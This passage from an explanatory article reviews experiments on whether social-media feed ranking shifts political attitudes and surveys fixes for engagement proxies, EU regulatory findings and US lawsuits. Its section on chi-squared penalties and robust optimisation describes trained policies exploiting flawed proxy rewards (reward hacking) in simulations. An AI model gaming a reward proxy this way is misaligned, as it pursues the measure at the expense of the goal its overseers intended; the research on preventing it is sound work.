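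The study that recorded recommendations had 1,181 participants and would most likely include none of these followers. The four-year panel would include about 31, but spread over four years, they would hardly affect its monthly averages. The panel also did not record recommendations, so researchers couldn't distinguish these followers from people who had looked for the videos on their own.

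## Whether ranking algorithms change political attitudes

To test whether feeds change people's minds, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare their survey answers afterwards. Even a complete record of what people watched would not show this. The experiments' results look contradictory, partly because people often treat three separate outcomes as one.

An *issue opinion* is a view on a particular question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. *Affective polarisation* is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. *Party identity* is the party people consider themselves part of, such as the Democrats or the Republicans. Any of the three can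 change without the others. A Democrat might start to want stricter immigration rules but still identify as a Democrat and dislike Republicans as much as before.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments that recruited 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. Because outside researchers can't change YouTube's recommendations, the experiments used a site built to look like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations taken from YouTube.

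In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. Some got slanted recommendations, with three of the four on the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got a balanced list, with two on each side. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again straight afterwards, and the researchers placed their opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

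The slanted lists raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but opinions hardly moved. In one of the two minimum-wage experiments, slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the scale, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Almost all the other effects on opinions, trust in the media and affective polarisation were too small to distinguish from zero.

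The experiments were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion. Among moderates given slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced lists, the opening video made no clear difference.

However, the two kinds of list differed by only one video in four. People made at most four choices, so an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points means slanted lists led them to watch, on average, only about 0.25 to 0.5 more like-minded videos. A change that small could hardly have had a large effect on opinions.

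The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole claim more directly. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable extra effect on opinions compared with the constant ones.

The researchers don't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, effects on a small group of susceptible people, or effects of YouTube's recommender before it changed. For ethical reasons, they also avoided the topics that cause the most concern, such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, said they can rule out "modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term" (Pavlak, 2025, *Research Record*).

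### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a much longer test on real platforms during the 2020 American election. Working with Meta, they moved a random sample of users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

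People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

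However, Meta was changing the ranked feed during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The measures were meant to slow the spread of viral posts and increase the moderation of inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

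Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues, using separate Facebook data, found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

As a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set to 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59. If the emergency measures cut the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the difference between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only part of the study and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. It could also be larger, because a surge of election misinformation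 may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

The criticism weakens any claim that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. It bears less directly on attitudes. The experiment may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually restrained version of the ranked feed, and the usual version might have had more effect, but Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. Meta funded the original study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works.

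### Switching the ranking on at X

Guess and colleagues studied people who lost a ranked feed they were already using. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite change in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

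About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table shows the differences between these groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
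|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party identity and affective polarisation combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. The comparison for switching it off was the larger of the two, with about 3,760 people rather than about 1,200, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect.

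A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, the measure of how much people prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose from 37.8% to 42.5%. The share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%, and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%.

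### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists were also more common in the ranked feed (27.3% against 21.5%), while posts from news organisations were much less common (11.3% against 26.7%).

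Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people follow accounts that the ranking shows them. Someone who sees an activist's post in the ranked feed may follow that activist, and will then still see the activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed.

The data fit this account. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked one followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of those who had switched would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

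This could explain the earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. People in that study had used ranked feeds before it began, so the ranking may already have influenced which accounts they followed. Removing the ranking for three months would then have had little effect on their attitudes, even if it had changed those attitudes earlier. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who stopped using Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, which fits this explanation because they also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. But nobody has tested the explanation on Facebook by giving the ranked feed to people who had never used it.

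People on X who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news than the other group. The researchers adjusted for such differences and the main results held, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who dislike having an algorithm choose for them might respond differently when it does.

### A move to the right is not a drift to the extremes

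In the experiment, opinions moved to the right on average, but this doesn't mean they became more extreme. On a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), a person who goes from −1 to −0.5 has moved to the right and closer to the centre. Giving more priority to inflation or crime is also well within mainstream politics.

Some details do point towards stronger partisanship. The effect on beliefs about the Trump investigations was largest for statements that few people accepted. Gauthier and colleagues take this to suggest that the effect was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the two parties' supporters ended up further apart on these issues, even though they felt no colder towards each other. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

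The experiment also does not show that ranking by engagement caused the shift, because X's ranked feed differed from the chronological one in several ways. It added posts by strangers, showed fewer posts by news organisations, and may have reflected the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, so his ownership alone is unlikely to explain the feed's lean to the right.

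Engagement is a plausible cause. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. In Epstein and colleagues' data from 2024, the posts with the most engagement fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A formula that rewarded popular posts could therefore favour the right without anyone intending it. To test this, researchers would have to vary the weight on predicted engagement while keeping the rest of the ranking the same.

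### Changing which posts people see

Researchers can also leave a platform's ranking in place and change how much of one kind of content it shows. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users in summer 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

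In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for seven days, which cut exposure to them by 91%. On the 100-degree thermometer, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than the control group did. In a second experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics. Exposure rose by 23%, and feelings towards the opposing party cooled by 2.5 degrees. Neither change had a significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

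Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise, as the data are consistent with a true warming of anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and a true cooling of anywhere from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. The last survey came one day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

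*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings over a longer period, on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Most of the rankings promoted posts likely to reduce hostility between the parties, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, they reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is very small, but it suggests that changes to a feed can still affect attitudes after months.

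A trial on YouTube found no effect on political attitudes from recommending more news. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, recruited 2,142 frequent users and analysed the 1,188 who were active enough. For some of them, a browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks. The videos came from a balance of reliable left, centre and right outlets. YouTube counted them in the person's viewing history and recommended more news.

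News rose from 4.5% to 18.7% of the videos these participants chose to watch, and was still 8.7% in the week after the extension stopped. A banner reminding other participants of the benefits of news had no clear effect. Watching more news made no detectable difference to affective polarisation, support for democratic norms, political participation or the ability to judge whether claims were true.

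Yu and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks may have been too short. People watched about one extra news video for each day they used YouTube. The analysis of attitudes is also weaker than the analysis of viewing because it compared people by how much news they watched, which was partly their own choice, rather than just by their randomly assigned group.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side.

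| Change to the feed | Length | Issue opinions | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site | 23 minutes | Almost no change | No clear change |
| Ranking switched off on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No change in polarisation | No change |
| Ranking switched off on X | 7 weeks | No change | No change |
| Ranking switched on at X | 7 weeks | Shift to the right | No change |
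| Fewer hostile posts on X | 7 days | Not reported | Warmer towards the other party |
| More news on YouTube | 2 weeks | No change in judging claims | No change |
| Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 6 months | Not reported | Very slightly lower |

The length of the experiments doesn't explain why their results differ, because a seven-day experiment found an effect and a three-month one did not. The direction of the feed switch explains more, at least for issue opinions on X.

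Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Opinions about current events probably change more easily than party identity, which many people hold for decades. A measure of polarisation can also miss a shift shared by both parties. If Democrats average 2 on a seven-point issue scale and Republicans average 6, and both move 0.2 to the right, the gap is still 4, so a study that measured only the gap would report no effect.

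Platforms also differ in how much politics they show. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, so a change in ranking there affects a lot of political content. A similar change on a service that people use mainly for entertainment or family news might affect their political attitudes less.

The two results from X on affective polarisation are the hardest to reconcile. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable one. This fits the experiment that removed almost all hostile posts, since switching between X's own feeds changes the amount of hostility much less. It fits the second experiment less well, because an increase of only 23% was enough to cool people's feelings. That experiment took place in an election year, among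 people who already saw a fair amount of politics, and its true effect could be close to zero.

Some of the null results may also reflect small effects that the studies could not detect. In the six-month experiment, the ranking that added news reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. The YouTube news trial, with 430 people who received the hidden videos and 336 in the control group, was far too small to detect an effect of that size. Even for X, the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations for the combined measure of party identity and affective polarisation.

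All these experiments changed individual participants' feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Milli and colleagues, who found that people felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading ranked tweets, point out that the Facebook and Instagram study could not measure how ranking influences what people post. This could make the ranking's effect look smaller than it is, both in that study and in their own comparison of Twitter's two feeds.

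## Ways to repair the target and what they cost

A company that wants to replace its ranking, as researchers did in the six-month trial on Facebook, Reddit and X, needs a better target than engagement and a way to tell whether the new target works. Alternatively, it can keep engagement as the proxy and optimise it more cautiously.

### Training on survey answers

YouTube's "valued watchtime" depends on a model that predicts how viewers would answer a survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test of a similar approach, in which a ranking model learned from questionnaire answers as well as behaviour. The model increased watch time, time in the app and satisfied answers compared with the platform's usual ranking, and reduced dissatisfied answers.

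For this change, the platform did not have to trade engagement for satisfaction. But it measured satisfaction with questionnaires, which had also supplied the training signal, so the result shows that the system got better at getting users to report satisfaction. A measure not used in training, such as interviews with a sample of users, would be a stronger test.

Survey results also depend on who replies. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender built for research, where very few users answered the weekly surveys even though the team kept them short. If 60% of a video's viewers are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do, 75% of the answers will be positive. If the gap in response rates is wider for some kinds of video than for others, a model trained on the answers will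 rank those videos too high.

### Working out which behaviour indicates value

Another approach treats value as a *latent variable*, which affects what people do but can't be observed directly. Suppose a user values half the posts in a feed, and likes 10% of the posts they value but only 1% of the others. After a like, the probability that the user valued the post rises from 50% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. If the user replies to 2% of each kind, a reply leaves the probability at 50%. A ranking based on these probabilities would give weight to likes and none to replies, without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

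Those percentages are hard to estimate when no one has recorded which posts the user valued. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt built a model of this kind for Twitter in 2021. They assumed that people who click "see less often" on a tweet do not value it, and used that assumption to estimate what other behaviours indicate. If the assumption is wrong, the error affects every other estimate. The percentages can also change once the ranking relies on them, because people who post will start asking for whichever response it rewards.

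### Rewarding people's return

A company can also judge a feed by *retention*, meaning whether people come back over the following days or weeks, instead of by session length. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a one-day workshop of industry and academic experts, finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. It also finds that retention rises further when platforms add measures of quality or ask users whether they want to see particular posts, which gives companies a commercial reason to use surveys.

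In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves, the most moreish feed would have made each session longer, but it drove users away altogether. Measuring retention would reveal that failure. It would not reveal a less severe one, because a user who gets a net value of 1 from each visit keeps opening the app, just like a user who gets 20. A return visit in this model shows only that the user expects the app to be better than nothing.

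### Letting users choose the values

In 2019, YouTube lowered the ranking of certain videos but kept the same target. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough change on X, in which users decide what the feed should promote.

GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the 19 basic values from Epstein and colleagues' survey. Its scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's total was the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight for that value. If a user weights caring at 1 and power at −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets 4 points, while a post that scores 5 for caring and 6 for power gets 2.

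The researchers showed people two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one ranked by values and one by X, and asked which was which. In the first experiment, with 141 participants, the values-ranked feed promoted a single value that the person held strongly, and people identified it in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 participants set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight and 62% if they had changed more.

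When people could adjust all 19 weights, the resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to X's (rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because sorting the posts alphabetically would probably give a similar figure. The experiments also tested whether people could recognise their chosen feed, but not whether they preferred it or would still use it a month later.

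Value-based ranking can also distort feeds. On average, posts in the new feeds expressed every group of values more strongly, including those that users promoted less. A post that expresses no values scores zero, so a useful bus timetable would rank below a short post urging kindness. Users might also filter out anyone who disagrees with them. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by how much people wanted to see them, hostility fell, but mainly because the ranking removed hostile tweets from the other side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can suppress a value, or adding posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal.

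### Rewarding approval across groups

*Bridging-based ranking* promotes items that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses it in Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The published model predicts each rating as

a constant + the rater's general leniency + the note's general quality + (the rater's viewpoint × the note's viewpoint).

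The model learns the viewpoints from patterns of agreement in past ratings. It then favours notes with high general quality, meaning the approval that shared viewpoints do not explain.

Suppose 70% of raters lean left and 30% lean right. They rate two notes as follows:

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval among all raters | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
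| Note A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Note B | 95% | 15% | 71% | 55% |

A simple vote would choose B because the left has more raters. Bridging chooses A.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports evidence that engagement from a diverse range of people is an effective sign of quality. But two opposing groups can agree on something false, and a complaint from a small minority may get little support from either side. People can also game the measure by first voting with one group and then approving the other group's posts. Even when bridging works, its political benefit may be small, as it was in the six-month trial of alternative rankings.

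### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can also keep a flawed proxy and limit how far a system moves away from behaviour they already trust. *Correlated Proxies* starts from a proxy that has a correlation r with the goal under a trusted policy. Training then maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. The term χ² (*chi-squared divergence*) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved. For each combination of state and action, take the share of time that the new policy spends there and divide it by the trusted policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

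The formula protects against situations that are rare under the trusted policy, where nobody has checked that the proxy works. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the trusted policy spends 0.1%. Then χ² is about 9.8 and the more widely used KL divergence is about 0.37. If the state were 100 times rarer under the trusted policy, χ² would rise to about 1,000, but KL would rise to only 0.83. The heavy-tailed exploit with a KL divergence of 0.15 would have a χ² of about 100,000.

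The theory also gives a guarantee. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy,

gain in the goal ≥ [gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1. If χ² is 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the goal could fall by up to 0.25, so the designer can't be sure that training has helped.

The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses in them, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy's actions, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

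The table shows how well policies achieved the goal in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study flawed rewards. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
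| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented all three collapses. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic one. Good pandemic policies may have been too different from the trusted one for the penalty to allow them. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the goal itself. Outside a simulation, a designer would have to estimate r and choose the strength without measuring the goal.

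Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the original guarantee weak. Their method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst goal that has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a similar penalty and a stricter bound. In the example where χ² is 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. When χ² is 4, it barely helps and allows a fall of 0.24. In five simulated environments, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one. It guarantees nothing about behaviour that the trusted policy never shows, because the correlation doesn't cover it.

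### Choosing at random from the best options

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more directly. A quantiliser takes the options that a trusted policy might choose, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would choose each. This makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous and q is 10%, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 100,000. A system that always picks the highest-scoring option might choose the disastrous one every time.

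Quantilisation gives a weaker result when the proxy works well. In the earlier example of noisy scores, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options had an average goal value of 2.3, compared with about 1.2 for a random choice from the top 10% and about 1.9 for one from the top 1%. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. A system that picks from the top 10% at each of five steps can make a particular sequence up to 100,000 times as likely, so it is safer to apply the method to whole plans. Quantilisation also offers little protection if harmful options are already common, as misleading headlines might be in a feed.

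Language-model developers can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and judge each answer by its lowest score. Suppose three models give one answer 12, 3 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, but only because of one score that looks like an error. The lowest-score rule picks the second answer. This helps only when the models make different mistakes. If the people who supplied the training data all preferred long answers, every model may overrate length. The rule can also reject an excellent answer because one model scored it too low.

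### Controls and outside checks

Users can correct a feed themselves if it gives them controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* finds that people often make little use of these controls, but when they do use them, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. The controls therefore provide good information about a minority of users and may do nothing for the rest.

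Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from platforms to study risks to society. Researchers can use such data to check a platform's claims, and it could reveal ranking changes like the emergency measures that complicated the Facebook and Instagram experiment. However, the right does not let researchers assign users to different feeds.

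### What European regulators want changed

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create (Article 34) and to take reasonable steps to reduce them (Article 35). In 2026 the European Commission used these duties to challenge the design of several feeds.

In February, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". In July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanç, 2026) reports that it wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective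 screen-time breaks and make recommendations less dependent on engagement. The breaks would need testing, since celebrity sleep reminders on a Chinese platform increased late-night viewing.

On 6 November the European Commission made a further preliminary finding, about what it calls the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* uses the term to mean repeated exposure to similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. The videos don't have to become more extreme, so audits that found no drift towards extremism don't contradict the finding.

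Part of the Commission's criticism, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, is that TikTok gives viewing time more influence than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. That would prevent the feed from counting a long, unhappy view as a reason to show more of the same. It would also remove most of what TikTok knows about people who watch but never press anything, and the remaining signals, such as likes, have faults of their own.

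TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. The findings against TikTok and Meta were still preliminary in November 2026, and both companies could respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the maximum would be about $11 billion if it reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

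On 11 November, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let adults switch off features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament want such features off by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) likewise argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. Existing controls change few feeds because few people use them, which supports these critics. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the law.

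### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have considered similar designs after users claimed harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a young woman who said that addiction to social media had made her depressed and anxious. It awarded her $6 million, with $4.2 million to come from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and both companies have appealed.

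No second verdict followed in the more than 3,300 related cases in California's state courts. Two teenagers were due to take their claims to trial in the autumn. TikTok and YouTube settled with both before the trial, and Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap's settlement on 2 November ended the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

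In the largest settlement, Meta agreed in August to resolve claims by nearly all the states by paying them up to $18 billion over ten years and limiting how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). More than 1,000 school districts have also sued social media companies. One small district in Kentucky was due to receive $27 million under settlements that cancelled its trial.

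These payments give companies a reason to change their designs, but they are poor evidence of how ranking affects people. A company may settle to avoid the risk of a larger award, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the design caused harm. The lawsuits also target autoplay and infinite scroll, so even a verdict against a company would not necessarily mean that its choice of proxy was at fault.

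### Does every repair create another proxy?

Sceptics can point out that none of these repairs gives a system the goal itself. Survey answers, expressed values and approval across groups are measurable stand-ins for it, and a system can over-optimise any of them. Penalties and quantilisers limit the damage but need a trusted policy, and a company's trusted policy may be the same feed it is trying to repair.

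Commercial incentives make this objection stronger. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often choose which changes to launch by their effect on engagement. A company that keeps only the repairs that raise engagement is still optimising for engagement. The same habit appears in published research. *MTRec* (2025) proposes a model of users' real satisfaction, but cites a 7% rise in viewing time in a live test as evidence of success. The comparison system was trained on clicks, so viewing time could have risen simply because MTRec recommended fewer videos that people open and abandon. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) aims to correct bias in satisfaction data, but counts watch time, time in the app and likes among its "user satisfaction metrics".

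Several flawed measures can be better than one if they fail in different cases. In the earlier model, a system uses one noisy score to choose the best of 1,000 options. The table shows the results when it averages several scores, each as noisy as the first.

| Measures the system averages | Average goal value of the winner |
|---|---|
| One | 2.3 |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 2.6 |
| Four, with unrelated errors | 2.9 |
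| Two, with errors that correlate at 0.8 | 2.4 |
| A perfect measure | 3.2 |

A second measure helps much less if it has nearly the same flaws as the first. Watch time and time in the app both overrate compulsive viewing, so combining them gains little. A survey has different flaws, such as polite answers and missing replies, and would add more. But strong optimisation can still find videos that score well on every measure for the wrong reasons. A company could guard against this by keeping one measure out of training and refusing to launch any change that worsens that measure.

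This reply addresses the measurement problem better than the incentive problem. A company can serve both its users and itself when surveys increase retention, but if those interests conflict, a better measure only shows the company what it is giving up. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, protecting users' original preferences reduced engagement by 30%. A fine or settlement gives a company a reason to accept such a loss only if it expects to pay more for leaving the feed unchanged.
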